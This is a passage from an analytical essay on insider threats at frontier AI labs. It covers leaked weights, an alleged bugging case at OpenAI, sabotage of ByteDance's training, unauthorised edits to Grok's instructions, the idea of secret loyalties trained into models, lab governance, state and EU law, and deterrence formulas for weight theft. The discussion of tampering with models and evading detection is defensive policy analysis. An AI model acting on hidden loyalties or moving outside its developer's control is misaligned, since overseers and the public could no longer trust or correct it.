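Model weights have leaked, though. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. No one has shown that either leaker worked for the developer, and both developers had already given the files to outsiders, so these leaks hardly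 count as thefts from a lab. But they show that one person with legitimate access can put a model permanently out of its developer's control.

How much a leak harms a company depends on the model. Meta lost little that it wanted to keep, since it later let anyone download LLaMA's successors. A company that lost an unreleased model with dangerous abilities would be much worse off, so the two leaks are poor evidence of how well labs guard such models.

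### A recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed sensitive research, product plans and dealings with government agencies (IANS, *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, planted it about two days earlier. He had permission to be in the building but not to use that room. Prosecutors also say that cameras filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building that day.

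The FBI arrested a Saudi OpenAI engineer over a covert recording device on 9 October, after the company dismissed him and referred the matter to the bureau. OpenAI said that it had used its own AI models to identify him, and that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Dunya News, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device*, 2026). He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He pleaded not guilty in November (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026).

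It is much less clear whether a foreign government was involved. Prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). They allege that this person was recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI project (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets that Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). Alfozan's lawyers say that the official is related to his wife by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem.

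The complaint does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the alleged recording. According to a defence motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation is not over. According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), a judge released him on a $1 million bond in late November, and prosecutors then asked the court to put him back in custody, with a hearing due on 3 December.

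Prosecutors have so far described much stronger evidence that Alfozan planted a recorder than that anyone sent him. Messages about a job in Saudi Arabia are as consistent with an engineer's ambition as with spying.

### Using a model without permission, and changing one

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. One member reportedly had access through work for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access had reached Anthropic's own systems. The group reportedly wanted to try the model, not to attack anyone with it.

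This was misuse rather than theft, because the weights apparently weren't taken. But if the report is right, curious hobbyists got round the restrictions of Project Glasswing. Bloomberg learnt of the access from a source, without whom the public might still not know about it.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has made the clearest accusation of tampering. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Chinese media reported that the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its computing resources, and put the damage at tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said the reported damage was seriously exaggerated and that the interference had not affected its commercial models. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The intern reportedly denied the accusation. A few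 weeks after the lawsuit became public, an image-generation paper with the intern as lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, insiders changed the instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users noticed that the instructions told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said someone had made an unauthorised change and bypassed its review process. It promised new checks but did not name the person.

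Changing a chatbot's instructions is much cruder than training a secret loyalty into its weights, and anyone who can edit the instructions can undo the change within minutes. But both changes to Grok's instructions were politically slanted and affected a model the public was using. Users discovered them from Grok's answers or from the instructions themselves. A secret loyalty that stayed inactive until its owner needed it would give users much less to notice.

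### Taking secrets to a rival

A large part of the public record consists of accusations about employees who changed jobs. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he sold about $7 million of xAI stock and copied confidential material about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited several xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. The judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI, as opposed to the departing employees, but allowed xAI to file a revised version.

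Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, made similar claims in September 2025 against a competitor, Mercor, and a former employee who had joined it. Scale alleged that the employee had taken more than 100 documents about its customers. Mercor said that the employee had some old files in a personal account, but that Mercor had not looked at them and did not want Scale's secrets.

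In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, the alleged recipient of Apple's secrets. Apple's claims include stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles and the use of recruitment for espionage (Forlini, 2026, *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*). *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* (Gurman, 2026) traces the dispute to an engineer at OpenAI.

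A lawsuit of this kind is weak evidence that a theft took place. Companies that are losing staff have a commercial reason to sue, and engineers often leave a job with old files on a personal device without planning to use them. Trade-secret law also affects which cases appear, because it lets a company sue without persuading a prosecutor. The suits do suggest that employers look for leaks mostly among departing staff.

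### Three safety researchers and an outside evaluator

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The alleged mishandling concerned their work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). OpenAI has not said what they shared, as Bot Mutiny notes in *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

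The three researchers OpenAI fired all worked on safety and had recently written about it in public. They accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and the company said it had dismissed them over a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a letter, they argued that such abrupt firings would leave other employees unsure what they could say and weaken a culture in which researchers raise safety concerns.

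In 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He thought he was actually dismissed because of a memo warning the board that the company's security was poor. OpenAI denied that the warning had led to his dismissal.

The contents of the 2026 disclosures are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people OpenAI fired had endangered its secrets, told an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know, or done both in the same disclosure. The firings look like ordinary security under the staff-threat mapping, but under the leader-threat mapping they might have removed three of the people best placed to warn others about the leaders.

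### Motives and accomplices

The table sorts the cases by apparent motive. Apart from Ding's theft convictions, these are accusations, press reports or the companies' own accounts.

| Case | Act | Apparent motive | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Copied chip and supercomputer designs | Money, through his own start-up | One, with alleged help over a badge |
| Li, xAI | Alleged copying of Grok secrets | Rival job | One |
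| Former Scale AI employee | Alleged taking of customer documents | Rival job | One |
| xAI and Apple suits against OpenAI | Alleged use of recruits to obtain secrets | Rival job | Several |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Alleged planting of a recorder | Unknown; prosecutors point to a foreign state | One charged |
| Researchers, OpenAI | Alleged mishandling of information | Ideology (concern about safety) | Three |
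| Intern, ByteDance | Alleged sabotage of training | Grievance | One |
| Mythos Preview users | Reported use of a restricted model | Curiosity | A small group |
| Grok, xAI | Unauthorised changes to instructions | Unknown, possibly political | One blamed in February; nobody named in May |

Money and a rival job are hard to separate as motives. When the FBI arrested Ding in 2024, the US attorney in San Francisco said in a Justice Department statement that he had been secretly working "to enrich himself" and two Chinese companies. But he also wanted to run his own company, which is not in itself a criminal aim. In Boix and Svolik's terms, a rival employer or a group of investors comes closest in these cases to a challenger who makes an ally a better offer.

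No court has found that an insider in these cases acted for a foreign state. Ding's case came closest, but the judge found too little evidence. Yet a government can gain from a theft it did not order. In late 2023, Ding applied to a Chinese government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. His start-up, Zhisuan, proposed to train large AI models, and prosecutors said its documents included plans to replicate and upgrade Google's platform for China's needs, according to Business Today (2026). A programme that rewards people for bringing home useful knowledge can attract thieves whom no one recruited as spies, which makes it hard for a court, and even harder for an employer, to tell ambition from espionage.

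Most of the accused seem to have acted alone, particularly where the accusation is theft. In the group cases, the hobbyists were more or less sharing an illicit login, and the employees in the recruitment suits may have had only a new employer in common. The safety researchers shared a concern they had already expressed in public.

The nearest example of an alleged conspiracy to steal secrets involves phone chips. A grand jury indictment made public in February 2026 charges two sisters, both former Google engineers, and the husband of one of them over secrets about the processor in Google's Pixel phones (*Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Prosecutors also allege that the three transferred information to Iran (*Former Google Engineers Indicted Over Trade Secret Transfers to Iran*, The Hacker News, 2026). If the charges are true, the conspirators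 found people they could trust within their own family. The regimes Quinlivan studied chose their guards partly for special loyalties, and the same kind of tie can help plotters.

The table is better used as a list of things that can happen than as a source of percentages. Its nine entries, some of which cover more than one case, are far too few to show how much of the problem is due to grievance, for example. They also come from companies that differ in how readily they sue and disclose incidents.

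### Thefts that nobody has reported

An insider's act becomes public only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it. Nobody knows how often either happens, but suppose labs detect 30 per cent of weight thefts and 30 per cent of detected thefts become public. Each theft then has a 9 per cent chance of becoming known. If there had been five thefts, the chance that none became public would be 0.91 to the fifth power, or about 62 per cent. Unless both true percentages are high, several thefts could have happened despite the lack of a confirmed case.

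Careless insiders are probably more likely to be caught. Ding appeared at a conference, whoever bugged OpenAI left a recorder in a meeting room, and Grok's odd answers were visible to millions of people. A patient insider who copied a file and told no one would leave no such signs. Labs may have become better at spotting large data transfers since Ding's time, and OpenAI's use of its own models to trace the recorder suggests that investigations are getting faster, but neither is evidence of how many past thefts they missed.

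Disclosure is also patchy. Early in 2023 a hacker broke into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and the break-in became public only when *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. The hacker was an outsider and apparently did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. But a company that keeps such an intrusion quiet for more than a year might well do the same with an employee's misconduct, since dismissing someone under a confidentiality agreement attracts less attention than a trial.

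Misuse by senior people is the hardest kind to detect, because they often control the investigation. In a case from outside AI, Peter Williams, a former executive at the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets (Arab News, *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities*, 2026). Williams had run the company's hacking-tools unit and sold some of the tools to a Russian broker. According to news reports from the time of the plea, Williams had also been overseeing the company's inquiry into the leak.

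At an AI company, a chief executive might not even need to interfere with an inquiry. The engineer whom xAI blamed in February 2025 had acted without approval, so the company could call the change a breach. If Musk had ordered the same change, it would have been an ordinary instruction from the head of the company, and xAI would have had no incident to report.

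## How do a firm's law and incentives differ from a regime's?

In Svolik's account, no outside authority can enforce agreements between a dictator and his allies, and either side can resort to force. An AI company and its staff can go to court, and neither has an army. These differences remove some of the reasons inner circles break up. But courts are much better at enforcing promises about money than promises about how a company will use a model, and they can do little about a stolen file once it is abroad.

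### What courts enforce

An engineer can sue a lab that withholds salary or vested shares, which are shares the engineer has already earned by staying long enough. The ruler's allies in Boix and Svolik's model can't sue. If the ruler claims there is a crisis and pays them nothing, they can only consider joining a rebellion. Because a lab's staff can go to court, they rarely have that reason to turn on their leaders.

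Courts are less useful to staff when the promise concerns the company's purpose. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. People familiar with the team later told reporters that it never received that much, and both its leaders resigned in May 2024. The leaders had no obvious legal claim, since a public announcement is not normally a contract with the employees who rely on it. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit, but a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May, according to Fortune (2026).

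A company can also use contracts to discourage criticism of its leaders. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back departing employees' vested equity unless they agreed not to disparage the company. It dropped the terms after journalists published them. A court might well have refused to enforce them, but an employee would have had to risk losing valuable equity to find out.

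The law gives a company more help against a thief. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a US company can ask a federal judge to stop someone using a stolen secret, and it can recover its losses. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can award additional damages of up to twice that amount. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did against Linwei Ding. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a lab that didn't could lose its legal protection.

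Computer-crime law is less useful against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he used for his job. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the main federal hacking statute, because he was entitled to see the information, whatever his reason for looking. On that reasoning, an engineer with permission to query an unreleased model does not break this part of the statute by querying it for a bad purpose. Using the model to attack a bank's computers would still be a crime, and the statute's separate provision on deliberate damage to computers could cover tampering.

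These laws do little to stop a chief executive who orders the same acts, because the company owns the secrets and decides who has permission.

### Foreign buyers and harm nobody can pay for

A court can do little about a foreign buyer of stolen trade secrets. In 2011, an engineer at the Austrian subsidiary of the American company AMSC secretly copied AMSC's wind turbine control software for Sinovel, a Chinese manufacturer that was then AMSC's largest customer. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. According to the Justice Department, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce, because of the theft. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, and the judge imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Prosecutors had also charged two Sinovel employees, but they lived in China.

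Model weights would be at least as hard to recover. A judge can order a thief to delete a copy, but nobody can prove it was the only one. Such an order is useful against a US rival, which has offices and customers and could not openly sell a stolen model, but nearly useless against an intelligence service or criminal group that plans to run the model in secret.

Compensation fails when the harm far exceeds what the person responsible can pay. Suppose an engineer with $20 million steals a model, and the recipient uses it for a cyberattack that costs the public $50 billion. If a court took everything the engineer had, it would recover 0.04 per cent of the loss. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid causing it. The same applies to a lab if the harm could exceed what the company is worth, or if the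 law does not hold it responsible for what thieves do with its model.

### What this does to punishment and pay

On its own authority, a lab can at most dismiss a disloyal engineer, cancel any unvested shares and sue. Only the state can imprison anyone, and a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges.

In Boix and Svolik's formula, an ally deserts once the offer reaches s∗ = ρ∗(r + b), and the punishment r is certain if the rebellion fails. For a lab, r is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company identifies the culprit and a court acts. In the earlier example, b was 1, r was 0.5 and ρ∗ was two-thirds, so an ally deserted for an offer of 1.0. If the chance of punishment is only 30 per cent, r falls to 0.15 and an offer of 0.77 is enough. To bring the threshold back to 1.0, the lab would have to raise b from 1 to 1.35. The formula describes a group revolt, so it can't predict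 how often engineers will steal.

The penalty itself may also be small, as it was for Ding, who received less than a year in prison.

Plotters who succeed in a coup usually escape punishment because they then control the police. An engineer who succeeds in copying the weights gains no such protection, and prosecutors can still bring charges years later unless the engineer has moved to a country that will not extradite.

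Enforceable pay also weakens the leaders' control over their staff. Suppose 0.6 of an engineer's reward has vested and the leaders cannot take it back. Only the other 0.4 depends on loyalty, so the formula becomes s∗ = ρ∗(r + b − v), where v is the protected part. If the law also shields the engineer from punishment, as it does some whistleblowers, the cut-off falls from 1.0 to 0.27. Under the leader-threat mapping, this helps because staff are readier to resist. It is a drawback under the staff-threat mapping, since a thief with the same vested shares also has less to lose, although the thief still faces the punishment r.

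### Who can lawfully remove the leaders?

A dictator's allies usually have to risk a coup to remove him. The directors of a Delaware company can vote to dismiss its chief executive, and if the chief executive disputes the result, the state's Court of Chancery can decide who holds the office. A lab leader's job security therefore depends largely on who chooses the directors.

Anthropic divides the choice of directors between a trust and its founders, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold another single share, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. The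 trust's role has grown over time. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it was to elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

The trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they could not give Dario Amodei orders. To remove him as chief executive, they would have to replace any of their directors who disagreed and then rely on the new majority to dismiss him.

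The trust's right to choose a majority of Anthropic's board is of little use if the trustees leave a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that as of 7 October the trust had not replaced a director who resigned in May. The trust and the shareholders had each chosen three of the remaining six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably be a conflict, but a vote on how to guard or train a model might not. The trust is also entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which would give it time to act through its directors.

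The founders' special share gives them much more power than their financial stake would. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company. On those figures, the seven founders together own roughly 10 per cent, and would own about 2 per cent after giving away the 80 per cent of their equity that they have pledged. They would keep 50.1 per cent of the general vote in either case.

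But the founders can use that vote only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the special share follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders. With all seven founders still involved, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would need the support of two of the other five. The founders are a very small ruling coalition, but they have written rules and a known penalty for failing to agree. The special share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days.

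Anthropic also plans to give employees other than the co-founders shares that carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the trustees, because the founders would need their votes. In Svolik's account, a dictator's allies have to threaten a coup to get that kind of influence.

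Shareholders will find it harder to replace the board after the founders have gone. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This protects the company from a hostile buyer, but it also slows lawful attempts to replace directors who have failed.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue over how the directors strike that balance. The shareholders suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A few long-serving employees could probably meet the $2 million threshold together. They would struggle to win, because the law protects directors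 who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to oppose the change. One concession lets the Foundation halt the release of a model, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring. The concession the group considers most important requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions (Not For Private Gain, 2026). A director should therefore not be able to reject a safeguard for the model weights because it would reduce profits.

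But when OpenAI restructured, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, and they are unlikely to remove themselves. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

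A lawful removal can fail, as it did at OpenAI after the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to resign, many with the prospect of a job at Microsoft. Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The directors had the legal authority to replace him, but the staff were the coalition he needed to govern, and they supported him.

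The episode fits what the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company. Fortune describes this as the risk that the guardians of a company's mission harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. The risk is a reason to doubt Anthropic's trust as well. The trust has never publicly tried to remove a chief executive, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff would accept such a decision.

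Google DeepMind has no separate guardian. It belongs to Alphabet, whose management can replace DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, much as it could any other senior employee. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. If a leader of DeepMind misused a model, Alphabet's management could intervene. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes, so when the two agree, the other shareholders cannot outvote them.

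xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes, so its shareholders cannot remove him against his will. xAI started as a benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. Of the four labs it comes closest to Svolik's established autocracy, although Musk, unlike an established autocrat, is still subject to courts and regulators.

### California, New York and the European Union

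California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This covers theft and tampering by insiders, but it applies less clearly to a change ordered by the chief executive, because such a change is harder to call unauthorised.

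The company also decides how strong the protection will be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider", even for decisions as serious as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might otherwise notice that managers were ignoring the rules. The scores measure companies' public promises as of late 2025, so a lab's actual security may be better or worse.

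A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Unauthorised copying of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A lab that discovers an engineer has taken its best model may therefore have no duty under this provision to tell the state until someone is hurt, which is another reason the public record of thefts may be incomplete.

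Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act asks for more. It sets binding duties for the most capable models, and companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, companies must defend against insider threats. They have to keep a record of the devices that hold unreleased weights, restrict access to people who need it, run background checks on those who could read or alter the weights, and look for signs of tampering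 in training data. They can use other measures if these give the same protection. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a better one.

Signatories to the code must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned $16.8 billion every quarter, the maximum would be about $2 billion, two thousand times the maximum under California's SB 53. These rules should do more than SB 53 to make a lab guard against its engineers, but they are less useful against its leaders, because they decide who has access.

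### Whom an employee can tell

SB 53 protects some employees who report their company, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any the employee has accused. A similar exclusion would have mattered at L3Harris, where Peter Williams was reportedly overseeing the inquiry into his own leak.

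These protections are narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another role who noticed something odd in the training data would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who discovers that the chief executive is training a model with a secret loyalty may struggle to show that it poses such a risk or is illegal.

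Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 does not name evaluators or journalists as recipients, so it would probably not protect a disclosure made only to them. This could matter in cases like that of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. Federal trade-secret law has a similar limit, giving immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

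New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, but the state's general labour law provides some. It covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and it extends to dangers to public health or safety that may not be illegal. In the EU, signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from their models.

### The right to leave

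Moving to a rival is treason for a general but only a change of jobs for an engineer. Almost all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor are unenforceable in California, where most of the leading US labs have their headquarters. British law gives employees less freedom to move. In 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to non-compete agreements of up to a year, while continuing to pay them.

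This gives an unhappy engineer an alternative to rebellion that carries no r. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues used it when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a dictatorship, a faction that left the ruling coalition to set up a competing power would probably have to fight. A lab that lets people leave peacefully should face less sabotage from staff who feel trapped, though it also has to watch what departing staff take with them.

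Employees' right to leave can both help and hurt when a lab's leaders are the danger. Employees can threaten to resign en masse to make a chief executive change course, although OpenAI's employees used that threat in 2023 to bring back a dismissed one. Resigning one at a time may weaken resistance. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, those who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to go, so it loses its most active critics. If a lab's most worried researchers resign every year, the remaining staff could end up objecting to very little, without the leaders having to dismiss anyone.

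### Investors and the cost of going slowly

Investors have less formal control over some labs' leaders than company law would normally give them. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns buyers of its ordinary shares that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. Amazon and Google, which hold much of their stake in non-voting shares, have even less formal say. But labs need so much money that even leaders whom investors cannot dismiss have to persuade customers to pay and, if revenue falls short, investors to provide more. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion it has committed to spend on computing power.

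A coup would harm a dictator personally, so he spends heavily on preventing one, as the regimes Quinlivan studied did. A lab has an incentive to underspend on security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on outsiders. Suppose better security would cost a lab $100 million a year, partly in slower research, and would reduce the annual chance of a theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the lab $5 billion, the measure saves it an average of $50 million a year and is a bad investment. If a theft would also cost the public $50 billion, the measure saves the lab and the public a combined average of $550 million a year. We should therefore expect dictators to spend too much on coup-proofing, and labs to spend too little on security unless a law or a large fine changes their incentives.

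Competition makes the shortfall worse. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and it will not slow down on its own. For a lab in that position, a rule that makes researchers wait for approval takes up their time and may also give a competitor the lead.

Anthropic may have narrowed its own security standard under this kind of pressure. It made the change in May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which would have to meet the standard. As the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out, the new version no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights. Those employees could steal the weights most easily, and Anthropic may simply have concluded that it could not yet stop them.

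## Why can one engineer do what a lone plotter cannot?

An engineer who can already read a model's weights may well succeed in copying them alone, whereas a plotter who moves against a dictator alone will almost certainly fail. In Boix and Svolik's model of dictatorship, an ally who wants the ruler gone may still stay loyal because he fears that too few others will rebel. The engineer doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do, so a lab lacks the protection that a ruler gets from his allies' doubts about one another.

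### Copying and displacement

A coup removes the ruler from office, and everybody soon knows about it. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and the model working as usual, so the lab may never find out.

If the lab discovers that an engineer has stolen a copy of its model, it can't reverse the theft, because whoever holds the copy can make more. By contrast, the Soviet hardliners who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held out for only three days before he returned to office.

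If a rebellion needs two-thirds of a ruler's 300 allies, one disloyal ally is no danger to him, but one disloyal person is enough to steal a model. The risk of theft therefore rises with the number of people who can copy the model. Suppose 500 people can copy it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one is willing is 39 per cent. With ten people, it is 1 per cent.

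### From coordination to detection

We can extend Boix and Svolik's reasoning to theft, which they did not write about, by comparing what an engineer gets from stealing and from not stealing. Let b be the pay and prospects the engineer would lose if dismissed, r the punishment if caught, v the value of the copy to the engineer, and q the probability that the lab catches the thief.

An honest engineer gets b. A thief who escapes notice keeps the job as well as the copy, and gets b + v. A thief whom the lab catches loses b and suffers r, but still has v if the copy has already reached a buyer or a hidden server. On average, stealing is therefore worth v + (1 − q)b − qr. An engineer who cares only about this average steals when it is greater than b, which means when

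v > q(b + r)

This formula has the same form as Boix and Svolik's s∗ = ρ∗(r + b), with detection in place of coordination. The two match for slightly different reasons. A loyal ally may lose b, because the rebellion can succeed without him. An honest engineer keeps b whatever anyone else does, but a thief who escapes notice keeps it too. In the earlier discussion of punishment, r included the chance of identifying the culprit. Here q covers that chance, and r is the average penalty for someone the lab has caught.

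Suppose b is $10 million and r is as bad as losing $5 million. In Boix and Svolik's model, a rebel who acts alone is certain to fail, so he would need an offer of more than $15 million. A thief with a one-in-ten chance of being caught needs a copy worth only $1.5 million.

The result changes if the lab catches the thief early enough to recover the copy. The thief then loses v as well, and steals only when

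v > q(b + r)/(1 − q)

The table gives the value, in millions of dollars, above which theft is profitable. In the middle column, the lab recovers the copy in half of the thefts it detects.

| Chance of catching the thief (q) | Thief always keeps the copy | Lab recovers half of the copies it detects | Lab recovers every copy it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
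| 0.9 | 13.5 | 24.5 | 135.0 |

Rewards and penalties deter theft only to the extent that it is likely to be detected. When q is 0.1, an extra $1 million of pay raises the first threshold by just $100,000. Doubling q to 0.2 raises it by $1.5 million, as much as doubling both the engineer's rewards and the punishment.

When a lab catches thieves matters at least as much as how many it catches. A lab that catches half of them before the copy gets out has a threshold of $15 million, slightly higher than that of a lab that catches nine-tenths of them afterwards. Google found Linwei Ding's main uploads so late that, if he had taken a model, it would have been far too late to recover it.

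No lab has published an estimate of q. It may be low for an insider with professional help. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said its security standard still did not cover "sophisticated insiders" because defending against them required more investment than it had made.

The formula has at least two weaknesses. First, engineers act on what they believe q to be, so excellent monitoring that nobody knows about will catch thieves without deterring them. Second, v need not be money. An engineer who steals out of conviction, or because someone is threatening a relative, may value the copy more than any salary could offset. For such people, a lab has to rely on preventing the theft rather than deterring it.

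### What a thief still needs

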